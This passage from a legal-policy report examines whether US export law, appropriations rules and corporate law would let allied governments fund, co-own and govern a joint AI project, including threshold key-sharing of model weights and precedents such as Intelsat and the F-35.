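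They would do the arithmetic modulo a large prime and give founder *i* the value *f(i)*. Any six values determine the polynomial, and therefore *s* = *f(0)*. Five values are consistent with every possible *s*, so five founders who pooled their shares would learn nothing about the key.

If all shares were equal, six allies could decrypt the weights without the United States if they had a copy of the encrypted file. They could then act despite American opposition, which MacAskill's voting rules never allow. This possibility also makes the export question harder.

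Under the Commerce regulations, sending unclassified technology abroad is not an export if end-to-end encryption of an approved standard protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. An encrypted file containing an unclassified model could probably go to Ottawa or Tokyo on this basis. But anyone who sends a decryption key knowing it will lead to an unauthorised release needs the same permission as for the technology itself.

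One share of the key cannot decrypt the weights or reveal anything about them, so sending it alone is probably not an export of the model. But BIS would be unlikely to consider one share in isolation if the same agreement sent eight shares and the encrypted file to allied governments that could combine them. The better reading is that the sender would then need the same permission as for sending the complete weights. ITAR supports this reading because it requires authorisation to provide access information that "can cause or enable" a foreign person to see the unencrypted data.

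The complete weights of an unlisted commercial model could go to all eight allied capitals without a licence today, so the shares could too. The answer changes with the type of model:

| Model | Are the shares likely to need approval? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified and unlisted | Not at present | Commerce could impose a requirement by letter or rule |
| Unclassified, but Commerce requires a licence for its weights | Yes, if allies could combine the shares | BIS, with review by other departments |
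| On the Munitions List | Yes, unless an exemption applies | The State Department |
| Classified | Yes; the Commerce and ITAR encryption rules cover only unclassified data | The responsible agency, under disclosure policy and the President's authority |
| Contains Restricted Data on weapons design | Yes, and only Britain among the eight could qualify for the data under section 144(c) | The President, after an agreement goes through congressional review |

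If the Energy Department owned the model and Congress had authorised the joint project, the department could use the government exemptions instead of applying for an export licence. A contractor distributing the shares for the department would need written authorisation naming all eight recipients. Neither exemption would permit the transfer of classified information or Restricted Data.

Engineers could remove much of the difficulty by encrypting the weights a second time with a key that only the United States held. Six founders would still have to agree, but the United States would always have to be one of them, so no group of allies could open the file alone. The allies would keep the protection MacAskill wants for them, since the United States would need five of their shares, as long as it had not kept an unencrypted copy.

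Running the model raises a larger export question than storing it. Chips generally need the weights in usable form, so running the model in a Japanese data centre would put usable weights in Japan, whatever had happened to the shares. The project would need any permission the rules required for that transfer, and hardware that could stop the data centre's operators from copying the weights while the model ran.

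## What can the executive branch spend, promise or accept without Congress?

The executive branch can spend money on a joint AI project only if Congress has already provided it for that purpose. Officials can promise to ask Congress for more. They generally cannot commit money from future years, or keep an ally's contribution, unless a statute allows it. The Defense Department has such statutes for joint work on conventional defense, but the Energy Department would need clearer authority to run a large project partly on allied money.

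### What counts as an appropriation

Under the Appropriations Clause in Article I, money may leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". Congress usually passes one act to set up a programme and another to pay for it. An act that approved an AI partnership with Britain and Japan would not fund the partnership unless it also appropriated money.

In the leading modern case, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that an appropriation need only identify a source of public money and the purposes for which officials may spend it. The Court rejected lenders' argument that the bureau's funding was not a real appropriation. Congress lets the bureau, which regulates consumer lending, draw on the Federal Reserve's earnings without asking for money each year. The bureau's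 director decides how much it needs, up to a cap of about $734 million in 2022.

Congress could therefore give an AI project a standing source of money, such as the fees that companies pay to use federal computers. Allies would not have to worry about an annual vote, although Congress could still repeal the arrangement. The Constitution limits appropriations to "raise and support Armies" to two years, but since 1904 executive branch lawyers have read that limit as not covering weapons and equipment, so it would probably not apply to a fund for military AI models.

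Even a secret federal project needs an appropriation. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry 2010) describes how seven congressional leaders helped fund the Manhattan Project by hiding its money in the Army's budget and telling the appropriations committees not to question certain items. The project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of 1946, and most members of Congress who voted for the money did not know its purpose.

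### Why a treaty cannot spend money

A treaty cannot replace an appropriation, even if every senator supports it. The D.C. Circuit explained why in *Edwards v. Carter* (1978). Sixty members of the House sued to stop President Jimmy Carter from transferring the Panama Canal by treaty without a House vote. The court ruled against them, finding that a treaty can transfer federal property. But it contrasted property with money, which the Constitution allows the government to spend only under an act of Congress. The court thought taxes also require an act of Congress, because revenue bills must begin in the House. A treaty therefore could not fund an AI project through a levy on technology companies.

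Neither a treaty nor an executive agreement can authorize spending without an appropriation from Congress. The House has claimed the right to refuse money for treaties since 1796, when it voted to fund the Jay Treaty by only 51 to 48. In the 1990s Congress withheld part of the US dues to the United Nations, and by the UN's count the United States eventually owed more than $1 billion. The treaty obligation remained, but no official could lawfully pay the debt without an appropriation.

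### Limits on commitments

Other statutes restrict how officials use the money Congress provides. Graduate School USA, which trains federal employees, describes three tests for every financial commitment. Congress must have funded the purpose, the need must arise while the money is available, and the amount must not exceed what is left. The first test comes from the purpose statute, 31 U.S.C. § 1301, which would bar the Energy Department from training a model with Britain using money Congress had provided to clean up old nuclear sites.

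The Antideficiency Act covers promises as well as payments. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on expending and obligating amounts* bars federal employees from committing more than the available appropriation. They also may not sign a contract to pay money before Congress appropriates it, unless another law permits this. A knowing and wilful violation is a crime, but prosecutions are almost unheard of. In practice, the main deterrents are workplace discipline and the duty to report violations to the President and Congress.

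The Antideficiency Act would prevent the Secretary of Energy from promising to compensate allies for any damage a federal AI model caused them, because nobody could know in advance whether the claims would exceed the department's budget. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has long objected to such open-ended promises. Allies that wanted compensation would therefore need either a promise with a fixed limit, backed by available money, or an act of Congress.

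GAO's *Antideficiency Act* also lists a general ban on accepting voluntary services, meant partly to stop people from working without pay and later claiming wages. Japanese engineers paid by their own government could probably still help at a federal laboratory if a written agreement ruled out any claim against the United States.

### Why an allied cheque needs a statute

Officials also need authority from Congress to spend an ally's money. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the Treasury, unless another statute lets their agency keep it. If Japan sent the Energy Department $1 billion to buy chips, the department would ordinarily have to deposit the money in the Treasury's general fund and would then need an appropriation to spend it.

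A related rule forbids augmentation, which means adding outside money to an agency's budget without Congress's permission. Otherwise a President could use foreign money to continue a programme that Congress had refused to fund. Officials in the Reagan administration did something close to this in the 1980s, when they raised money from Saudi Arabia and others for Nicaraguan rebels after Congress had cut off military aid.

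Congress has let many agencies accept gifts, but it granted this power agency by agency, as GAO's *B-149711*, an old list of these powers, shows. The Forest Service, for example, could accept contributions for forest research, but had to put the money in a special fund. The Energy Department can accept gifts too, but a payment that buys votes or access to a model is not really a gift. According to Graduate School USA's *How to Analyze Miscellaneous Receipts and Gifts in Federal Appropriations*, an agency needs express authority from Congress to accept a gift if the giver expects the United States to do something in return.

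The department's laboratories also do paid research for outside sponsors, including foreign ones. Britain could buy a safety test from Oak Ridge this way, but it would gain no say in the wider project.

Congress can authorize the executive branch to accept foreign money, as it did for AUKUS, the submarine partnership. The U.S. Code's *Acceptance of contributions in support of Australia, United Kingdom, and United States* lets the President accept Australian money for non-nuclear parts of the submarine work. The money goes into a special account and may be spent only on listed uses, which include expanding the American submarine industry. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter put Australia's planned payment at US$3 billion. In the Office of Rep. Trent Kelly's *Letter to SECDEF regarding Australian AUKUS funds* (2025), members of Congress insisted that this money should add to planned American investment.

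Congress has also created a more general account for the Pentagon. The U.S. Code's *Acceptance of contributions for defense programs, projects, and activities; Defense Cooperation Account* lets the Secretary of Defense accept money from any foreign government. Allies paid tens of billions of dollars towards the 1991 Gulf War, much of it through this account. But according to the text published by FindLaw, the Pentagon can use the money only as far as Congress authorises and appropriates it.

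Allies can avoid most of these difficulties by paying their own costs directly. Japan could buy chips, install them in a Japanese data centre and let the project use them, without any money entering a US government account.

### Joint defence research

Two statutes let the Pentagon run projects with allies without a separate act of Congress for each one. They are 10 U.S.C. § 2350a, titled *Cooperative research and development agreements*, and section 27 of the Arms Export Control Act, titled *Authority of President to enter into cooperative projects with friendly foreign countries* in the U.S. Code.

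| | Section 2350a | Section 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible partners | NATO and its members, major non-NATO allies, the European Union and other friendly countries | NATO and its members, and other friendly countries if the President finds that an agreement serves US interests |
| Permitted work | Research and development on conventional defence equipment | Research, development, testing and joint production of defence articles, and some purchases |
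| Cost sharing | Equitable, or unequal if a senior official finds in writing that this has strategic value | Each partner pays an equitable share of the full cost and receives an equitable share of the results |
| Notice to Congress | A report and a 30-day wait, only for countries in the "other friendly" group | A detailed certification at least 30 days before signing |

All eight allied founders in MacAskill's plan are eligible under both statutes. Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands belong to NATO, and the United States has designated the other four as major non-NATO allies. Under section 27, Congress must receive estimates of the total cost and of each country's contribution, but the agreement does not need its approval.

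The project's subject is a bigger obstacle. Section 2350a covers only projects that improve conventional defence capabilities, and section 27 has a similar military focus. A model that plans supply deliveries for allied armies would qualify, but a general-purpose model built mainly for science probably would not, even if soldiers could also use it. A model for nuclear command would fall outside section 2350a.

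Section 2350a also forbids using the project's funds to buy equipment or services from foreign governments, companies or research bodies. If half the computers were abroad, as MacAskill proposes, the Pentagon could not use those funds to rent space in a Japanese data centre. Japan would have to supply the space as its own contribution, which the statute lets partners make in goods and services as well as cash.

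Congress also lets the Pentagon accept allied money for these projects. Under 10 U.S.C. § 2350i, in the U.S. Code's *Memorandums of agreement*, the Pentagon may add a partner's payment to its own accounts, but may spend it only on that partner's share of the costs or on refunds to other participants. Section 27 lets the President sign contracts on the partners' behalf without using American appropriations, as long as they agree to provide their shares, including any cancellation costs, before payment is due.

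These powers support defence projects, so they would not cover most of the Genesis Mission, which is mainly scientific. Congress has encouraged wider AI cooperation without funding it. According to AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XIII, Subtitle B* (2023), one provision requires the State Department to report every two years on AI collaboration under AUKUS and to speed up technology transfers. Officials could not use that provision to pay for a data centre.

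### Joint management of the F-35

The F-35 fighter is the largest project to use this kind of authority. Eight countries joined the United States in developing it: Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Turkey. Together they promised roughly $4.5 billion, a small part of the development cost. Britain promised about $2 billion of that and got the most influence over the aircraft's requirements.

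Partner governments placed staff in the programme's office near Washington and sent representatives to a steering board. The board decides by consensus and refers disagreements to more senior officials. But an American officer or official runs the office, and the Pentagon signs the main contracts. A partner can delay changes to the joint arrangements by withholding its agreement, but it cannot order the American programme manager to stop work.

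The United States also kept control of the most sensitive technology. Britain threatened to leave the programme in 2006 because it feared it could not operate and upgrade the aircraft independently. The two governments reached an agreement that year, but in 2009 a Pentagon official confirmed that no partner would receive the full source code. An AI project could likewise let allies take part in its management and use its models while the United States kept the weights.

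In 2019 the United States began removing Turkey from the F-35 partnership because it had bought a Russian air-defence system, even though Turkish companies made hundreds of parts for the aircraft. The partnership is therefore a poor precedent for an allied veto, though it is a good one for shared costs and regular consultation.

### Spending bans and the Wolf Amendment

Congress can forbid cooperation by adding a rider, or condition, to a spending bill. A President who objects must usually accept the rider or veto the whole bill. The best-known example in science is the Wolf Amendment, which Congress has renewed in annual spending acts since 2011. It bars NASA and the White House science office from using their funds for bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies, unless Congress specifically authorises the activity.

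Later versions make an exception if the agency certifies to Congress in advance, after consulting the FBI, that the activity poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology and will not involve officials responsible for human rights violations. NASA used this procedure in 2023 so that researchers it funded could apply to study lunar samples collected by China's Chang'e 5 mission.

The 2011 dispute over the White House science office also shows how a rider works with the Antideficiency Act. The office spent only about $3,500 on the Chinese visit, but GAO reasoned that even this broke the act because Congress had made no money available for that purpose.

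A rider like the Wolf Amendment could stop the Energy Department's AI work with Japan. But the Wolf Amendment restricts bilateral activity, so the same language might not cover an organisation with nine members. Congress could close that gap by naming the organisation or banning all foreign participation.

The executive branch accepts that Congress may refuse to fund a programme, but not that Congress may use funding to control powers the Constitution gives the President alone. The Office of Legal Counsel's 1996 opinion on foreign command cited *United States v. Lovett* (1946) for this view. In that case, Congress had cut off the salaries of three officials it considered subversive, and the Supreme Court held that this was an unconstitutional punishment. *Lovett* shows that a funding law can violate the Constitution, but it concerned individual rights, not the President's power over foreign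 policy.

Defenders of Congress can reply that almost every foreign policy costs money, so the Appropriations Clause would have little force in foreign affairs if the President could ignore any condition that affected diplomacy. Even the Justice Department called the power of the purse "central to the Constitution's scheme of separated powers" in an opinion on a rider about lawsuits over Japanese wartime labour. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, the passport case, the Supreme Court also refused to endorse unlimited presidential power over foreign affairs.

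A ban on spending money to train models with Britain would almost certainly bind the President, because Congress has clear power over federal research and property. A ban on discussing such a project with Britain would be much more doubtful, because the President conducts negotiations. The hardest case would be a spending rider that allowed the project but required American negotiators to refuse allies a veto. The President could probably negotiate over a veto anyway, but could not make Congress fund the resulting agreement.

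### When the President withholds the money

Allies also face the opposite risk, that Congress provides the money and the President refuses to spend it. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a President who wants to cancel funding must ask Congress to rescind it, and may withhold the money for up to 45 days of continuous session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the President must release the money. The act also permits some temporary delays, for example to prepare for contingencies, but not because the President disagrees with the policy being funded.

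In 2020 GAO found that the White House budget office had broken the Impoundment Control Act by withholding about $214 million in military aid for Ukraine. President Trump and the budget director, Russell Vought, have since argued that the act is unconstitutional.

The 45-day period creates a weakness when funds are about to expire. In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid and related spending, much of which would expire at the end of the fiscal year, before the 45 days were over. GAO considers this tactic, known as a pocket rescission, illegal. Aid groups sued, but in September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while the case continued. The majority thought the act probably barred the groups' claim, and it gave weight to the possible harm to the President's conduct of foreign affairs.

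That was a preliminary order, but it is a warning to allies. The act expressly allows the head of GAO to sue for the release of funds but gives foreign governments no such right. Congress could offer better protection by making the project's money available until spent, so that a President could not wait for it to expire. It could also require payments on fixed dates and let allies take back unspent contributions if the American share did not arrive.

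### A ten-year project costing $100 billion

Suppose the United States agrees to pay 70% of a ten-year, $100 billion project and its allies 30%. In an average year, the United States would owe $7 billion and the allies $3 billion. Suppose also that Congress has appropriated $7 billion, but only for the first year.

The project needs a data centre that will cost $8 billion a year for three years. If the government cancels after the first year, it must pay the builder up to $1.5 billion. A firm three-year contract would cost $24 billion, of which the American share would be $16.8 billion. That is $9.8 billion more than Congress has provided, so signing the contract would violate the Antideficiency Act unless another statute allowed it.

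Officials could instead commit to the first year and keep an option to continue. They would need $9.5 billion to cover the work and the possible cancellation charge. If the project qualified under section 27, the allies would provide $2.85 billion of this and the United States $6.65 billion, which fits within the appropriation. If the Energy Department ran the project without a statute letting it use allied money, it would have only $7 billion, leaving it $2.5 billion short.

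If Congress provided only $4 billion in the second year and the allies still paid 30% of the total, they would contribute about $1.7 billion and the project would have to shrink by more than two-fifths. If they paid the full $3 billion, their share would rise to 43%. The agreement should settle in advance whether paying a larger share would give the allies more votes.

| Commitment | Can US officials sign it now? |
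|---|---|
| Consult allies before preparing each annual budget | Yes |
| Run joint safety tests with money already appropriated for them | Yes |
| Ask Congress for $7 billion next year | Yes, if the President has decided to seek it, but Congress may refuse |
| Pay $70 billion over ten years | Only "subject to the availability" of funds |
| Continue the data centre in its second and third years | Only "subject to the availability" of funds |
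| Spend the allies' $3 billion a year | Yes for a qualifying defence project; otherwise Congress must first authorise it |
| Refund allies if the United States withdraws | Only from money that a statute makes available for refunds |
| Compensate allies for unlimited damage | No, unless Congress authorises it |

The phrase "subject to the availability" of funds protects the United States from breaking the agreement if Congress refuses to pay, but it leaves the allies with most of the financial risk. They could limit that risk by paying in yearly instalments, each due only after Congress had appropriated the American share and the Treasury had made it available to the project.

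## Could allied governments own part of the project?

Allied governments could own part of the project, but what they got for their money would depend on its legal structure. They can already buy shares in a private company that works for the project, unless the US government blocks the investment. They could own part of a federal corporation only if Congress passed an act allowing it, and an international organisation like MacAskill's would also need an act of Congress. In a federal corporation, or in a contractor that handles secrets, the law makes it easier to give allies a share of the profits than voting rights, while an international organisation could give them both.

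### Separating profits from votes

A share usually gives its owner a claim on a company's profits and a vote in electing its directors. A company can separate the two by issuing non-voting shares or by signing a contract that pays someone as if they owned shares.

NASA negotiated a contract of this kind in 2000 with Dreamtime, a company that wanted to film on the International Space Station. NASA would provide access and services worth about $38 million in return for cash payments that rose with the value of a block of Dreamtime stock. The White House budget office objected that this was equivalent to owning non-voting shares, which it thought NASA could not do without Congress's permission. The Justice Department disagreed in *Applicability of Government Corporation Control Act to "Gain Sharing Benefit" Agreement* (2000), because NASA would own no stock and have no control over the company.

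A contractor on an AI project could promise Japan part of its income, which would give Japan a share in the company's growth without a vote. The Energy Department could not make that promise as easily, because its income normally has to go to the Treasury.

A government can also have a vote in a company without a share of its profits. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received a "golden share" that lets it veto decisions such as moving U.S. Steel's headquarters abroad.

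### Creating a federal corporation

The federal government has no general law for forming companies, so Congress charters each government corporation by a separate act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government Corporations*. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 prevents agencies from bypassing Congress by forming corporations under state law. Its current text, in the U.S. Code's *Establishing and acquiring corporations*, allows an agency to establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency only under a law "specifically authorizing the action".

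The Commerce Department broke this rule when it created Natcast, a non-profit company, to run a national semiconductor research centre. Congress had told the department to set up the centre as a consortium with private participants, but had not mentioned a new corporation. In 2023 the department chose a committee, which chose the company's trustees. The department also gave the trustees a 249-page guidebook with draft bylaws and a ready-made certificate of incorporation. The trustees incorporated Natcast in Delaware that October, and in January 2025 the department agreed to provide it with up to $7.4 billion.

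OLC found the arrangement unlawful in *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (2025). It reasoned that the department had established Natcast, even though private individuals signed the papers, and that Natcast acted as an agency because its only function was to spend federal money on a federal task. The department had a general power to enter into "other transactions", but OLC considered that the opposite of specific authorisation. OLC had earlier advised informally that the plan was lawful, while warning that the question was close, but it withdrew that advice.

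The Energy Department would face the same objection if it picked the directors of a joint AI company and asked British and Japanese lawyers to incorporate it. The result might be different if Britain founded a company for its own purposes and the department later hired it. The department would also need specific legislation to buy control of an existing AI company and have it act as an agency.

Congress could charter a corporation with outside owners. The U.S. Code's *Government Corporations* (2017) classifies the Federal Home Loan Banks as "mixed-ownership" corporations. Private financial institutions own those banks and elect directors.

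Congress also allowed foreign shareholders in the first Bank of the United States, which it chartered in 1791. But only shareholders living in the United States could vote by proxy, and only American citizens could be directors. By 1811 foreign investors owned about 70% of the shares but had little say in running the bank. They were private investors, so this precedent does not settle whether a foreign government should have a vote.

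The charter would have to authorize transfers of federal property as well, because Article IV of the Constitution gives Congress the power to dispose of that property and make rules for it. The Energy Department therefore could not contribute its supercomputers or model weights to the corporation, or sell allies a share of them, on its own authority. The charter would also need to let the corporation keep allied investments and pay dividends, since the rule against augmentation would otherwise be an obstacle.

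### A corporation that remains part of the government

Congress cannot exempt a corporation from the Constitution by calling it private. Amtrak refused to display a political billboard by the artist Michael Lebron, who sued, arguing that this violated his freedom of speech. In the law creating Amtrak, Congress had declared that it was not a federal agency. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was nevertheless part of the government for First Amendment purposes, because Congress had created it by special law to pursue government objectives and the government had kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

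The label still matters for rules that Congress controls. Congress could, for example, exempt an AI corporation from the Administrative Procedure Act or let people sue it where they could not sue an ordinary agency, but it could not exempt the corporation from the First Amendment. Suppose British shareholders wanted a federal model to refuse requests for political speech that is illegal in Britain but protected in the United States. If the corporation agreed, an American user could argue that it was censoring speech, and the British stake would be no defence.

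The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in its 2015 case about Amtrak's role in setting railway performance standards. The Court found that the political branches controlled most of Amtrak's stock (Justia, *Dep't of Transp. v. Ass'n of Am. Railroads*, 2015), and the President appointed most of its board. But Railway Age's *Implications aplenty in Supreme Court Amtrak ruling* points out that the Court was wrong about the common stock. Private owners held all of it, mainly American Financial Group and several freight railways, and the government's control came from its other powers over Amtrak. Allies could therefore own a good deal of stock in an AI corporation without making it private.

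In 2016 the D.C. Circuit struck down the law that gave Amtrak a role in setting standards, partly because it gave power to an arbitrator who, in the words of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, was "unconstitutionally appointed". The court also objected to letting a company regulate its competitors for its own benefit. In 2018 it removed only the arbitration provision and let Amtrak keep its role, because without the arbitrator Amtrak could not impose standards that the federal railway regulator opposed. An AI corporation that sold access to its models would face the same objection to self-interested regulation if it could set rules for rival laboratories without a federal regulator's agreement.

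### Voting the government's shares

If the United States owned 52% of an AI corporation, an executive official would have to cast its votes. The authority for this is *Springer v. Philippine Islands* (1928), which arose when the Philippines was an American territory. The Philippine government owned nearly all the stock of a coal company and a bank. The legislature gave the votes to committees of the American Governor-General and the presiding officers of its two houses, who could outvote him. When the presiding officers elected directors, the government challenged the directors' right to serve.

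The directors' lawyers argued that looking after public property was the legislature's job. The Supreme Court held that a legislature may make rules for government property but may not carry them out, and that appointing the managers of a government business is "essentially an executive act". The Court said it did not matter whether the people casting the votes were officers in the strict sense. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that nobody could divide the branches of government into "watertight compartments". He pointed out that members of Congress had long helped govern the Smithsonian Institution.

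In *Springer*, the Court interpreted the territory's governing statute, but it drew on a principle it found in American constitutions generally. Under that principle, Congress could not let one of its own committees cast the votes attached to the US shares. Letting a British delegate cast some of those votes would be just as doubtful, because the delegate would be choosing managers for American property without answering to the President.

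Congress can still set rules for the official who casts the American vote. It already instructs the Treasury to oppose certain loans at the World Bank, although Presidents have sometimes treated such instructions as advice. A charter could similarly forbid the American representative from voting to release a model that had failed a safety test.

An ally voting its own shares would be using its own property. But if the directors exercised significant federal authority, the Appointments Clause would still govern how they were chosen. The Office of Legal Counsel has long maintained that Congress may not use the corporate form as an "artifice" to evade the separation of powers. Britain could therefore vote on dividends or new share issues, but could not safely elect a director who decided which companies might use federal computers. It could propose a candidate for the President to appoint, as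 Panama did for the canal board.

Congress could widen the allies' role by giving the corporation fewer powers. If the corporation only trained models and sold access to them, there would be a better argument for letting shareholders elect some directors, as they do at the Federal Home Loan Banks.

### Foreign stakes in a private contractor

Allies would not need a new statute to invest in a private AI company, but the US government might review the investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, examines foreign investments for risks to national security. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which gives the committee its powers. The committee can impose conditions on a deal, and the President can prohibit it.

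CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. It can also review some smaller stakes in companies that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a role in important decisions. A government that wanted only dividends could often avoid review by taking none of these rights.

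CFIUS lists Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as "excepted foreign states". Qualifying investors from these countries are exempt from review of certain non-controlling stakes and from some filing requirements, but CFIUS can still review a deal that gives them control. In *Treasury Takes Action Related to Excepted Foreign State* (2023), the Treasury Department based the continued status of New Zealand and the United Kingdom on their own robust screening of foreign investment. The other four allies on MacAskill's list, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, do not have this status.

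In February 2026 the Treasury asked for comments on a "Known Investor Program", which would speed up reviews for foreign investors that met strict conditions, according to Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a "Fast Track" CFIUS Known Investor* (2026). An investor's nationality may not reveal who owns it. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* cites a German company that CFIUS flagged because it was a subsidiary of a Chinese investment firm.

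A company that handles classified work must also satisfy the rules on foreign ownership, control or influence. The government can demand different safeguards depending on how much power the foreign owner has:

| Safeguard | Usual situation | What the foreign owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner has too few votes to elect a director | Profits and its votes, but no access to secrets |
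| Security control agreement | The owner can seat a director but does not control the company | Profits, votes and a seat, with limits on access |
| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | Profits and a minority of the board |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The owner controls the company, which needs very sensitive information | Profits and a say in a few major decisions, such as selling the company |

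Under a proxy agreement, American citizens with security clearances cast most of the foreign owner's votes. A special security agreement leaves the owner more influence, and the British company BAE Systems has long run its large American defence business under one.

Owners from some allied countries also face less paperwork. Officials used to have to find that access served the national interest before a company with a special security agreement could see the most sensitive information. Since October 2020 they have not had to do this for American subsidiaries of companies from countries in the "national technology and industrial base", which are now Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

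Foreign governments face a stricter rule than private investors. 10 U.S.C. § 4874, *Award of certain contracts to entities controlled by a foreign government*, covers Defense Department contracts and the Energy Department's national security contracts. Neither department may award such a contract to a company that a foreign government effectively owns or controls if the work requires access to especially sensitive categories of information. The Secretary concerned can waive the ban if the contract is essential to national security.

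Under the Pentagon's procurement rules, a foreign government controls a company if it has the power to choose the company's officers or most of its directors. A 10% British stake would not normally give Britain that power. It is less clear whether the rule would cover eight allies that together owned 51% and agreed to vote as a bloc, because the statute refers to control by "a foreign government". The Secretary would decide, and could reasonably treat the bloc as a single owner. The ban would not apply to an unclassified science contract under the Genesis Mission.

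Congress has already made one exception with a close ally in mind, an easier waiver for environmental clean-up work. The Secretary may use it if the United States may exchange nuclear weapons data with the controlling government, and Congress must receive 45 days' notice. An AI statute could create a similar waiver for named allies.

### Federal stakes in technology companies

The US government has itself begun to buy stakes in technology companies. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in federal support, mostly grants that had not yet been paid out under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor production. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

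The administration cited the CHIPS Act as its authority for the Intel deal. The act does not expressly let the Commerce Department take shares in return for manufacturing grants, so the best legal basis is the department's power to enter into "other transactions". Two days before the deal, OLC had told the department that this power was too general to justify creating Natcast. The two positions are compatible, because the 1945 act requires specific authorisation only for a corporation that acts as an agency, and Intel makes chips for its own customers. But a court might not accept such a broad reading of "other transactions".

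In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to similar exchanges with nine quantum computing companies, worth about $2 billion in total. Deutscher (2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that officials were also considering stakes in leading AI developers. In one version, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that paid dividends to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. As of 5 June, Trump had confirmed the discussions, but the size of the stakes was undecided.

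None of these plans would give allies anything directly. If the government acquired shares in OpenAI, it would need authority from Congress to transfer some of them to Britain, and an executive official would vote the rest. A compulsory 50% stake would require an act of Congress, and shareholders would probably demand compensation.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes to spread ownership through the stock market instead. Under his "open global investment" model, one or more private companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. In Bostrom's example, a single country might own up to 20% of a company. Different classes of share could carry one, ten or a thousand votes, and countries might have to accept rules on responsible AI before their citizens could buy the shares with more votes.

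Suppose a company issued 90 million shares with one vote each and 10 million with ten votes each. An ally that bought 20 million of the one-vote shares would be entitled to 20% of the dividends but only 10.5% of the votes.

Much of this model is already lawful, because it relies on ordinary company law. Allied governments that owned shares could also generally sue in an American court to enforce their rights as shareholders, an option that most of the other arrangements lack. The main legal obstacles would be investment review and the rules for classified contracts. If the company became essential to national defence, the US government would have strong reasons to restrict foreign shareholders at the time when their votes mattered most.

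### How Intelsat was built in law

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's organisation, gave its members both profits and votes. Congress laid the foundation in the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, which created a private company, Comsat, and let it own a satellite system jointly with foreign governments and businesses. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), telephone and telegraph companies could buy half of Comsat's shares and the public the other half. Each group had six directors on the board, and the President appointed three more. The act also had the President supervise the company's dealings with foreign governments.

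Two linked agreements followed in 1964. Governments signed the first, which covered the organisation's general structure. Each government, or a telecommunications body it chose, signed the second, which covered money and operations. Comsat signed the second for the United States. Intelsat was then a joint venture, not a separate legal person, so the participants owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to what they had paid. Expected telephone traffic determined each participant's investment and number of votes.

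Comsat, the American member, started with about 60% of the votes. New members could receive no more than 17% in total, which kept Comsat's share above half. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed support from other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so if those three sided with Comsat, the European members could delay such a decision but not block it.

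The United States got these terms by promising to negotiate permanent ones later. The definitive agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. Comsat lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979. Each government now had one vote in an assembly, while investors voted in proportion to their shares in a separate body and on the board that ran the business.

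Comsat, a private company, held the American share of an international project. It would not count as a government corporation under *Lebron*, because the President appointed only three of its 15 directors. American laboratories and the public could own a similar company for AI, while allies held their stakes directly in the international organisation.

An international organisation avoids many of the problems of a federal corporation, because its directors would manage the organisation's property, not US property. The Natcast opinion is still a reason to get Congress's approval. If the Energy Department founded and funded the organisation without a statute, critics could argue that it was really a federal corporation. Approval would also let the President grant the organisation legal immunities under a 1945 law. Those would be limited, since the Supreme Court held in *Jam v. International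 Finance Corp.* (2019) that such organisations have no more immunity than foreign governments, which people can sue over many commercial activities.

### What a 10% stake could give Japan

Suppose Japan wants to pay for 10% of the project and receive 10% of the profits and the votes.

| Structure | 10% of the profits | 10% of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Federal corporation | Yes, if the charter allows dividends to foreign governments | On financial matters, if the charter allows it; not in electing directors with federal authority |
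| Private contractor | Yes, subject to any CFIUS review | Yes, with security safeguards if the company does classified work |
| Payment contract with a private contractor | Yes | No |
| International organisation | Yes, if the founding agreement provides for it | Yes, including votes on who runs the organisation |

Votes in a contractor may give an allied government less control than they appear to. Japan, for example, could help elect the company's directors, but the Energy Department would still set the terms of the contract and might own the resulting model. Japan's votes would matter more in an international organisation that owned the weights, and most if Congress let that organisation, rather than the Secretary of Energy, decide when to release a model.

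## Could a later President or Congress take the allies' rights back?

A later Congress could cancel any allied right that depends on US law, and a later President could cancel many of them without Congress. Britain, for example, gained a veto over the use of the atomic bomb in 1943 and gave it up in 1948, and Congress did not vote on either step. Allies can make their rights harder to take away by basing them on a statute, a commercial contract or, most securely, equipment in their own territory.

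### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

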